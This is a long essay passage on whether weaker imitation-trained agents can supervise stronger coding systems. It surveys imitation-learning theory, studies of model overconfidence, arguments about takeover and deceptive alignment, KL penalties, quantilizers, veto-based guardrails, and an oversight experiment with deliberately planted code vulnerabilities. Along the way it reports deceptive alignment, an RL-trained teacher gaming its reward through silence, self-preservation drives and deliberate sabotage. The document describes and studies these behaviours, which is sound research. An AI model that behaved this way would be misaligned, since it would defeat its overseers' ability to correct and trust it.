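Demonstrators who vary their behaviour are harder to copy. The imitator's error then generally shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the rewards also add up step by step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task length T, and in the worst case even asking the demonstrator questions during training does not help. People's writing varies a great deal, so language models trained to imitate it learn at the slower 1/√n rate.

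In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, imitators did not get worse as tasks got longer. But in a small language task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, its shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, since closing long strings requires a more complex network than closing short ones. On this explanation, the shortfall grows because the demonstrator is harder to imitate rather than because earlier mistakes lead to later ones, though a user who wants correct long texts would notice little difference.

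### When the model can't match its demonstrators

Realizability is the doubtful condition for language models, because it requires some setting of the network's weights to reproduce the probabilities of all human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give two cases where it probably fails: a network of limited size that models the text of the internet, and a small model that learns from a much larger one.

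Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's texts and the demonstrators', which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They show that even with unlimited data, next-token training can settle on a model whose distance is about T times that of the best model in the class, where T is the length of the texts in tokens. If the best model's distance is 0.0001, the trained model's could be around 0.1 for texts of 1000 tokens, and for 10,000 tokens the trained model could be almost useless. This can happen because the loss adds up errors token by token, and the model with the lowest sum need not be the one that produces the best whole texts.

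The data contain enough information to avoid this. A different estimator, which compares candidate models on complete texts, has an error within a constant factor of the best model's at any length T, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large networks. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do nearly as well. They also prove that this factor can grow in proportion to T for any method that minimises token-by-token losses. Their proof of the second result uses an extreme example in which the best model's error is 2^−T, which is still negligible when multiplied by T.

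A year later, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argued in reply, in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, that the growth comes from the distance used to measure error. If we measure error by the KL divergence over whole texts, which the log loss minimises, training gets within a constant factor of the best model whatever the length. A term proportional to T remains, but it reflects limited data and shrinks as the data grow.

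This correction is real but helps less than it first appears to. The factor doesn't grow with the length of the text, but it multiplies the KL divergence over the whole text, which usually does grow because it is the sum of the divergences at each token. If even the best model is off by 0.001 nats per token, its divergence over 1000 tokens is 1 nat, and a standard inequality then allows a loss of up to 70% of the reward range.

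Recent work on robots is more pessimistic. *Action chunking* means committing to several actions at once before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which an imitator's error can grow as fast as 2^T, and finds that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier situations reduces the compounding. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured whether errors in such a system grow or die out. Where the result was clear, errors commonly grew, and states in which they reliably died out were uncommon. The paper concludes that recovery needs explicit training on disturbed situations. Unlike a robot arm, a code reviewer can reread the page, but neither learns to recover from errors by imitating recordings in which nothing went wrong.

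| Assumption | Does a language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The same parameters serve every step | Yes |
| The total reward has a fixed range | Yes if one grades the finished job; no if every bad decision adds its own cost |
| The demonstrator always acts the same way | No |
| The model class contains the demonstrator | Probably not |
| The demonstrator labels situations the imitator reaches | Not in training on existing text; yes in on-policy distillation |
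| The environment in use is the one in the demonstrations | Often not, and least of all for a supervisor |

### The supervised system writes the supervisor's inputs

The last assumption matters most for a steering agent, because its environment consists largely of the system it supervises. The agent learned to review code from records of people reviewing other people's code. Once deployed, it reads designs, code and explanations from a system that programs better than those people did. It would therefore face distribution shift from the start, even if it made no mistakes.

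The shift should generally grow as the capability gap widens. A coding system slightly better than a good programmer writes code much like a good programmer's, while a far better one may use designs that nobody has written about. Some of the shift may be harmless or even helpful, since a stronger system could also write clearer code. Upgrading the coding system changes the agent's environment again, even if the agent stays the same.

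DAgger was made for unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't solve this problem because it needs a demonstrator who knows the right action in those situations. People who can't judge the stronger system's work can't label it correctly.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study imitators whose environment changes between training and use. They point out that even modest changes make the usual guarantees too weak to be useful, and that unlimited data from the old environment don't help if the new one leads to situations the old one never contained. They therefore let the imitator stop. Their method uses demonstrations from the old environment and recordings of the situations the same expert encountered in the new one, without the expert's actions. In the simplest case, it keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations, picks one to act, and selects a few of the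 others as validators. The imitator continues only while every validator would take the same action.

A few validators are enough. If one challenger and 99 validators are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, then by symmetry the challenger has at most a 1% chance of being the first of the hundred to disagree with the acting policy. Otherwise, a validator disagrees no later than the challenger would. A further argument extends this from a random challenger to any policy in the pool, including the expert's own. The resulting imitator rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

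For the billing project, the method would need recordings of a competent person supervising this coding system, with only the verdicts missing. If nobody can supervise it competently, the person in the recordings can't either, and the method is guaranteed only to do about as well as that person. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after a stop. A car can pull over, but halting a migration with half the customers on each system creates a new problem for the company.

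### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most of this theory assumes the learner can start again after each attempt, but a company, for example, can't restart its relations with its customers. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) analyses an imitator that learns while it acts in an environment that never resets. The imitator can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

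The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that says how probable it is given what the demonstrator has done so far. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
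3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually sum to less than one, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.
4. If it asked, it updates the weights using the demonstrator's choice.

Suppose two models remain in the top set. One gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "reject" 0.3, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then approves with probability 0.4, rejects with 0.3, and asks with 0.3. If both models gave 0.7 and 0.3, it would never ask. As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be.

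Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. They also prove that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over an unlimited future, so the imitator's questions become rarer, though they may never stop. The imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's, and the KL divergence between the two grows more slowly than the number of steps.

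The theorem most relevant to safety shows that if a bad event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, even though the imitator began in complete ignorance. The proof holds however bad the event is. But the bound is very loose. With two possible actions, 1000 steps, a starting weight of 1% for the true demonstrator, and α at 0.1%, the paper's formula gives a bound below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under about 10^−700,000.

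The imitator did far better than that in a toy example. It learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever left. But the true agent was among the half-million models, and each model contained only twelve numbers.

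When the demonstrator is a person, the natural list contains every program that could describe how the person acts. No computer can run that version, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Limiting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length. Cohen and colleagues also note that the list has to include the true demonstrator, which they call infeasible in many realistic settings, and that choosing α well requires estimating a starting weight that nobody knows.

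There is also a condition with an awkward meaning for supervision. The theorems on KL divergence and bad events assume that the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A coding system that could tell the person's verdicts from the imitator's, and behaved differently in response, would break that assumption. (Whether KL limits can keep a stronger system close to a safe imitator is a separate question.)

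A practical version would replace the list with a few trained networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite robotics experiments in which this made imitators more robust. Language models are a harder case because networks trained on much the same text may agree on a wrong answer.

### Do language models notice when they are out of their depth?

An imitator that can't compute its own uncertainty could still be useful if it gave a fair estimate of its chance of success when asked. Calibration and discrimination both matter. Estimates are calibrated if tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time, and they discriminate if the tasks that succeed get higher estimates than the tasks that fail. The usual score for discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores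 0.5.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All of the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family, where they were also less overconfident.

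On longer programming tasks, the team asked ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every use of a tool. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than at the first step, although the team had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked.

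*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the steering agent's job. Three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and a separate copy of the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Solutions that were correct | Average estimate by the reviewing copy | Discrimination |
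|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The copies discriminated slightly better when they saw only the task and the existing code, before anyone had written a solution. The differences were too small to be significant with 100 tasks, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the reviewer more confident and less attentive to how hard the task was. In one case, a copy's estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it saw a wrong solution.

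Doubt during the work was no more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A supervisor that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped nearly every task. This seems to conflict with the rising overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude models. The two teams used different tasks, model versions and ways of asking for estimates, so it is hard to conclude more than that the estimates depend heavily on the set-up.

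Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed solutions it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which a simple statistical correction could have done better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on wrong solutions than on right ones, but with this sample that difference could be due to chance.

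The study also bears on the plan to ask for help when several models disagree, which works poorly if the models are all overconfident about the same tasks. Before the work began, the three models, from three different companies, agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When they looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed in 44% of cases and were correct in 38% of those.

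Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may do better. But the reviewer in these tests was as capable as the system whose work it read, so the results are not direct evidence about a weaker reviewer. There is no obvious reason a wider gap in capability would make the reviewer's estimates more accurate.

Experience of failure can make a model more selective about the tasks it accepts. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, which paid a dollar for each success and charged a dollar for each failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost everything and made roughly nothing. The models were told the result of every attempt, but a steering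 agent can't count on that feedback. It gets the result of a failed test within minutes, but if the code it approved charges a customer twice, the customer may not complain until months later.

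## Can a safe imitator hold a stronger system to safe behaviour?

A steering agent that overrates finished code can let a bad module through, but one that pursued its own goals could do far more damage, because it sets the goals of a stronger system. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give a reason not to expect such a catastrophe from an advanced imitator of people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

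The conclusion covers only extinction. An imitator of people could still lie or approve a colleague's bad code, because people do. The first premise also gives less support when the imitator's situation differs from any person's. Nobody has ever worked as a million simultaneous copies in charge of a stronger machine, so the fact that people have never seized total control is weak evidence of what they would do in that position. The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, which is plausible provided the imitation stays faithful in such an unusual situation.

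### Six objections

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator would still be dangerous. In most of them, part of the network acquires a goal and takes over the rest.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. He argued that whatever makes those decisions has accuracy as a goal, and that the surest way to achieve most goals is to control everything that might interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that this decision-maker has no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world. During training, its choices have affected only the computation of the next prediction, and a model of cause and effect that stops there explains all the evidence. It can know a great deal about Earth, which helps it predict people, without knowing that its own choices change anything there. The reply works well for a network trained on a fixed record,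 but it is weaker for a model trained while it runs as a coding agent, because that model's outputs change files and its next inputs show the changes.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued instead that because people plan, an imitator that can predict their plans must contain something that can plan, and this planner will discover that controlling humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter object that a planner only computes a plan for the goal and the actions it receives. It can work out which emails a manufacturer would send without sending any. To be dangerous, it would have to plan over the contents of the computer's memory, which imitating a manufacturer doesn't require. This seems right. Even if another program executes whatever the imitator writes, it will be carrying out a human-like plan for a human-like goal.

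David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner may settle on the simpler rule and then take control to make sure it succeeds. But the simpler rule doesn't fit the data, because nobody in the data has taken control of the world to make sure a task succeeds. Krueger has suggested in discussion that neural networks learn in jumps and might grasp planning in general before they learn how limited human planning is. If so, the network would be dangerous while half-trained. The reply about the data still holds for the finished imitator, and developers can reduce the risk during training by giving half-trained networks nothing to control.

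Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that concludes it is inside a story about a superintelligence and continues the story to its usual end, a takeover. Cohen and Hutter point out that the human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so the imitator's text would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works. Their point addresses the fear of extinction, but it is less reassuring about using an imitator as a supervisor, since any author knows how a rogue machine might delete a database.

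Christiano's argument is the strangest, and he considers it only possibly correct. A predictor that gives weight to every simple explanation of its data might give some to the explanation that intelligent beings elsewhere are sending the data and will insert a few well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Such beings would have to choose which world to imitate. Cohen and Hutter argue that the explanation "this data comes from a world of the kind they would choose" is simpler than the same explanation with the beings added. Nobody can calculate how long these explanations are, but the comparison is convincing, and the worry applies mainly to idealised predictors.

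Deceptive alignment is the hardest to dismiss. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, with examples from reinforcement learning. In the version for imitators, the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner imitates people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons for doubt. First, the planner would need to believe that it continues to exist after the next adjustment of the weights, and predicting people gives it no reason to believe this. Second, it couldn't protect itself. Some part of the network has to compute what a human would do, and during training the planner only lets that answer through. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and gets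 more complicated if the planner and the imitating part share weights. Still, it makes deceptive imitators look unlikely, and experiments could test its claim about training.

### The demonstrators have to be people

The safety argument assumes that the demonstrators are human. A model trained on text by AI systems wouldn't see an example of an AI system taking control of humanity either, since none has done so. But the second premise has no equivalent for AI systems, because nobody can say that very few of them would accept human extinction. Cohen and Hutter themselves regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger, and a perfect imitator of such an agent would be as dangerous as the agent.

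This matters for supervisors trained by distillation, whose teacher models were usually trained with reinforcement learning. Public text also includes a growing amount of machine writing. Even a small share of it could have a disproportionate effect, because text by and about AI systems is the most relevant part of the data when the prompt describes an AI that reviews another AI's code.

Filtering may not solve the problem. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that student models fine-tuned on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model could pick up the teacher's traits, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers. This happened even though the experimenters had filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A steering agent could pick up traits from a coding system in the same way if a company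 built both on one base model and trained the agent on the coding system's output.

Imitating human text also carries some risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that language models may copy human drives such as self-preservation. Cohen is a co-author, and the warning is compatible with his argument, since people have that drive and humanity still exists. But a steering agent that tried to avoid replacement would be a poor supervisor.

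### Tying the stronger system to an imitator

Suppose the company does have a safe imitator of careful programmers. It could reward the coding system for good work while limiting how far the system's behaviour moves away from the imitator's. This is KL regularisation, and the penalty used in preference tuning is one form of it. If the imitator would perform an act with probability p, a system that otherwise behaves like the imitator can make the act certain at a cost of

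KL = ln(1/p)

For an act with a probability of one in a million, the cost is about 13.8 nats.

A small per-token limit can add up to a large budget. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token job has a budget of 20 nats. If the system uses the whole budget on the few tokens that matter, it can make certain an act to which the imitator gave a one in 485 million chance. Raising an act's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred takes only about 0.08 nats.

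The limit would still be reassuring if the imitator gave terrible acts a probability like 10^−100, because they would then cost 230 nats. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator can't be that confident in new situations. Their imitator considers every program that could describe the demonstrators, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The proof runs roughly as follows:

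1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrators well so far.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on acts to earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The data cannot distinguish the two programs. The second has a lower weight only because it is longer, as it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions.
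4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to reward-seeking behaviour. The optimiser can adopt that behaviour at a KL cost of about the extra length, in bits.

The penalty doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the behaviour continues. More data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In the billing project, "the first invoice dated 2030" is a simple event that has not yet occurred.

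A system can therefore be close to the imitator but infinitely far from the people being imitated. Suppose no reviewer would ever delete the backups, but the imitator's remaining uncertainty leads it to give deletion a probability of one in a million. The imitator is still an excellent model of the reviewers, with an error of about a millionth of a nat. A system that always deletes the backups has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the reviewers. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because the system would then raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the imitation were perfect.

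#### A teacher that says nothing

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the team also ran an experiment. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model from 2023, played a student in a written conversation. A second system, started from the same model, played the teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning. A small classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

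With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force the silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying. When the conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower.

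Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the trained teacher's behaviour probably differed more from that of people than from that of the model of people. Another language model compared the transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

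The models are old and the harm was trivial. The experiment also leaves one link in the theory untested, because silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded, rather than being simple because it was highly rewarded. It does show that an optimiser can find an odd, simple behaviour that a good imitator hasn't ruled out, and keep it up with little penalty.

A tighter budget also rules out some useful behaviour. One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper commented that people can reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps that no person would take, and a system tied closely to human behaviour would avoid those steps along with the dangerous ones.

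Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the online one described earlier, which asks for help. As long as that imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action, a system within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Nobody has yet found a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best that a superhuman system could do.

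### Capping how much likelier any event can become

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits how much the probability of each event can rise. It ranks the actions an imitator might take by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the imitator's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to that probability. No event can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator. With q = 0.01, an act with a one-in-a-million chance can rise to at most one in 10,000.

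A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from the imitator by at most 4.6 nats. A system limited only in its total divergence, also to 4.6 nats, could raise the probability of the same one-in-a-million act to about 38%. So the quantilizer protects much better against rare disasters for the same total divergence.

But the cap has to apply to a whole job. If the system quantilizes ten decisions separately, each can multiply the risk by 100, and a particular sequence of ten acts could become 10^20 times more likely. If the method is applied to the billing project as a whole, it picks at random from the best 1% of the systems that the imitator might have written. The result is roughly the best of a hundred human-level attempts, which may be good but loses most of what a far more capable coding system could offer. The guarantee is also relative to the imitator's probabilities. If people would never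 do something but the imitator gives it one chance in a thousand, the quantilizer may do it one time in ten.

### A predictor that can veto

A supervisor could predict an action's consequences and block it if they look too dangerous, instead of comparing the action with what people would do. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI that could do this. Its central model, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements about the world. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Predictor would assess a software patch before it goes live, estimating the patch's likely benefits and harms and how uncertain these are.

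The design moves away from imitation. It treats most text as a record that somebody made a claim, and the truth of that claim as a separate statement whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. In the earlier example, where most reviewers approve a buggy change, the Predictor should weigh the approvals alongside everything else it has learned, and it might still conclude that the code has a bug.

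The veto compares the chance of harm if the system acts to the chance if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a double charge is 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it. The patch raises the log-odds of harm by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

A supervisor with a veto could misuse it, for example by calling harmful actions safe. Bengio and colleagues try to rule this out by never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior. Their main theorem is

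probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can concentrate them a thousandfold, the bound is one in a million. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured R or C. The authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

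This argument about the supervisor's own motives is reasonable, but a stronger system under supervision could supply the coordination that training leaves out. If the coding system searches for plans whose danger the Predictor underestimates, honest errors are enough to let a dangerous plan through, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. The paper excludes from the theorem's scope adversarial queries, honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It also defines danger by what the available evidence supports, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would pass.

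TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, so he doesn't present Scientist AI as a weak supervisor. If LawZero can build a guardrail that capable, it would avoid the capability gap without showing how a weaker system could supervise a stronger one.

The July 2026 paper is still a design with proofs. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million in public funding for the next phase.

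### A penalty that adjusts to failures

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't require a supervisor that predicts harm accurately. The strong system proposes several actions and says how useful it expects each to be. One of them is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every proposal, and the penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's. The method then picks the action with the highest

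usefulness − λΔ

and updates λ, the level of caution, after seeing the result:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a safe one, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If λ is high enough, the baseline is always chosen. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss therefore approaches α or less, whatever situations come up, as long as the baseline is safe and the overseers give every other action at least a slightly different score.

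They tested this on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, a quick one that served as the baseline and two that took more work. In about half the cases, the most thorough patch contained a hidden vulnerability that the experimenters had told the model to insert. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch, and each copy also saw four randomly chosen files from the project.

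| Tolerated rate (α) | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The method kept close to its targets, and Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent. But the last column suggests that the overseers' scores added little. It shows how many issues one would expect to solve by choosing randomly between the quick and the thorough patch, in proportions that accept the same share of vulnerable patches. Using the overseers' scores solved only about one to four more issues out of 300. Most of the safety came from using the thorough patch less often.

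The method also has to learn whether each accepted patch was harmful. In the experiment this was known, because the experimenters had planted the vulnerabilities. Delays and random errors in this feedback do limited damage, according to further proofs in the paper. Unnoticed harm, however, can leave the true rate of harm well above the target. If reviewers find only one vulnerability in five, a target of 5% for the ones they find allows a true rate of about 25%. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the coding system has already deleted the only copy of the customer database.

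### Advisers that are only slightly stronger

Cole Wyeth has proposed crossing a large capability gap in small steps, using ideas from Abram Demski and others. A person with good values, called the principal, takes advice from a system only slightly more capable than they are, under rules that limit which advice the principal may use. Developers record what the two do together and train an imitator on the records. The imitator becomes the next principal and gets a slightly stronger adviser, and so on. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that the copying step is safe.

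In the most cautious version, the principal asks the adviser to prove or disprove a particular statement, and a program checks the proof. The principal learns only whether the proof succeeded, so the adviser can mislead only by withholding a proof.

An adviser can still do harm by withholding information, as a simplified version of one of Wyeth's examples shows. The principal can take $6 or draw one of ten sealed boxes, each of which either pays $10 or is empty. If the adviser proves that seven boxes pay, the draw is worth at least $7 and the principal should draw. If it proves this for only five, it may have hidden that the other five are empty, and the draw may be worth only $5. But if the principal knows that the adviser cannot open the other five, the adviser cannot have chosen what to hide about them. If each of those boxes has an even chance of paying, the draw is worth $7.50. A known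 limit on the adviser's ability therefore makes its advice more useful, which is why Wyeth wants the steps to be small.

He describes the rules for richer kinds of advice as an open problem, and he estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everybody did everything right. He now doubts that the plan is workable in its current form. The boxes example depends on a firm limit on what the adviser could have computed, but a language model may have done an enormous amount of the relevant computation during training.

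Byrnes used his AlphaZero thought experiment to criticise the copying step. He argues that if an imitator can't copy how people keep learning, each round loses more than it gains, so pure imitation is too weak. Adding another way to learn could make it stronger, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer give a reason to think it safe. In Byrnes's example, a program learns Pac-Man from players who are nice to the ghosts. If reinforcement learning then trains it to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

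Wyeth hopes for future imitators that learn as people do. These would escape the dilemma, but he agrees that imitation is not yet faithful enough for this.

The dilemma is less severe for a supervisor than for the system that does the work. A pure imitator that stays at human level could be strong enough to supervise a more capable system if checking the work takes much less ability than producing it. Wyeth's proof checker is the extreme case, since a simple program can verify a proof that nobody involved could have found. A proof checker would cover very little of a billing system, though, because most of it doesn't come with a proof.

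## Can a supervisor judge work it could not have produced?

Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku in a minute or two by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A person who has never managed to solve a hard Sudoku can do this as reliably as an expert. If supervising the billing project were like this, it would hardly matter that the steering agent is the weaker programmer.

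Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems take, puts such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. A hundred switches have about 10^30 settings, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

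Most computer scientists believe that solving such problems must be much harder than checking the answers, but nobody has proved it. They also long assumed that the time needed to solve the worst cases of SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of this hypothesis on 26 October 2026. If the disproof holds up, the gap in difficulty between solving and checking is smaller than experts thought, though it could still be enormous. The gap also varies from case to case. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that programs already solve SAT fairly well in practice.

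NP is lopsided in a way that matters more for supervision. If a tester claims that some sequence of payments charges a customer twice, the tester can hand over the sequence and the steering agent can run it. If the coding system claims that no sequence does, there is nothing comparable to hand over. A million passed tests leave the next sequence untested. Most complexity theorists believe that some claims of this kind have no short proof at all, and most claims about safety are of this kind, because they deny that something bad can happen. (In theory, interactive proofs between competing models let a weak judge check more of them.)

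When a proof does exist, checking it can take very little ability. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works. A steering agent with a Lean proof that the billing software never charges the same invoice twice could run the kernel and read the theorem without reading the steps of the proof.

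### Where checking stops being easy

A supervisor that relies on a proof checker would still have to read the theorem carefully. Suppose the theorem is that billing software never charges the same invoice twice. If the software issues a second invoice for the same purchase after a network failure, and the customer pays both, the theorem is true but the customer has paid double. Noticing the problem requires knowing that one purchase can produce two invoices, and a proof checker doesn't contain that information about the business.

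Other faults appear too late for a check to catch. The coding system might propose storing prices in a format that works perfectly today but would make it very hard to add a new currency in three years. The agent has to accept or reject the design this week, so it can only predict the consequences, and predicting them may take as much knowledge as designing the system well.

### Winning at chess with Stockfish

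*Steering systems* points out that someone who isn't good at chess can carry out an instruction to win by using Stockfish. They would beat a master while contributing only an accurate report of the position. This seems like very good news for weak supervisors, since the person directs a system far better at chess than they are and gets exactly what they wanted.

A beginner can supervise the chess engine Stockfish because the goal is checkable and the engine is designed only to reach it. The rules define checkmate, and a beginner can recognise it. Stockfish picks the moves it calculates to be best for winning.

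Without a checkable goal, the user needs skill again. Someone who wants a game that would teach a child about pawn endings can't get it by asking Stockfish for a win. They have to work out what such a game looks like, describe it in terms an engine can score, and judge the games that come back. Asking for "a billing system that works" is more like asking for the teaching game than asking for checkmate, because the user has to decide what counts as working and judge whether the system does it.

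Suppose the goal is still checkmate, but the engine has some other aim and deliberately loses one game in fifty to a favoured opponent. The weak player doesn't understand the engine's moves, so can't see a deliberate loss coming. The results will eventually show that something is wrong, which is good enough if the player can tolerate some losses. But that is too late if the lost game is the one that matters, or if the system is doing other work where a single failure could mean deleting the customer database.

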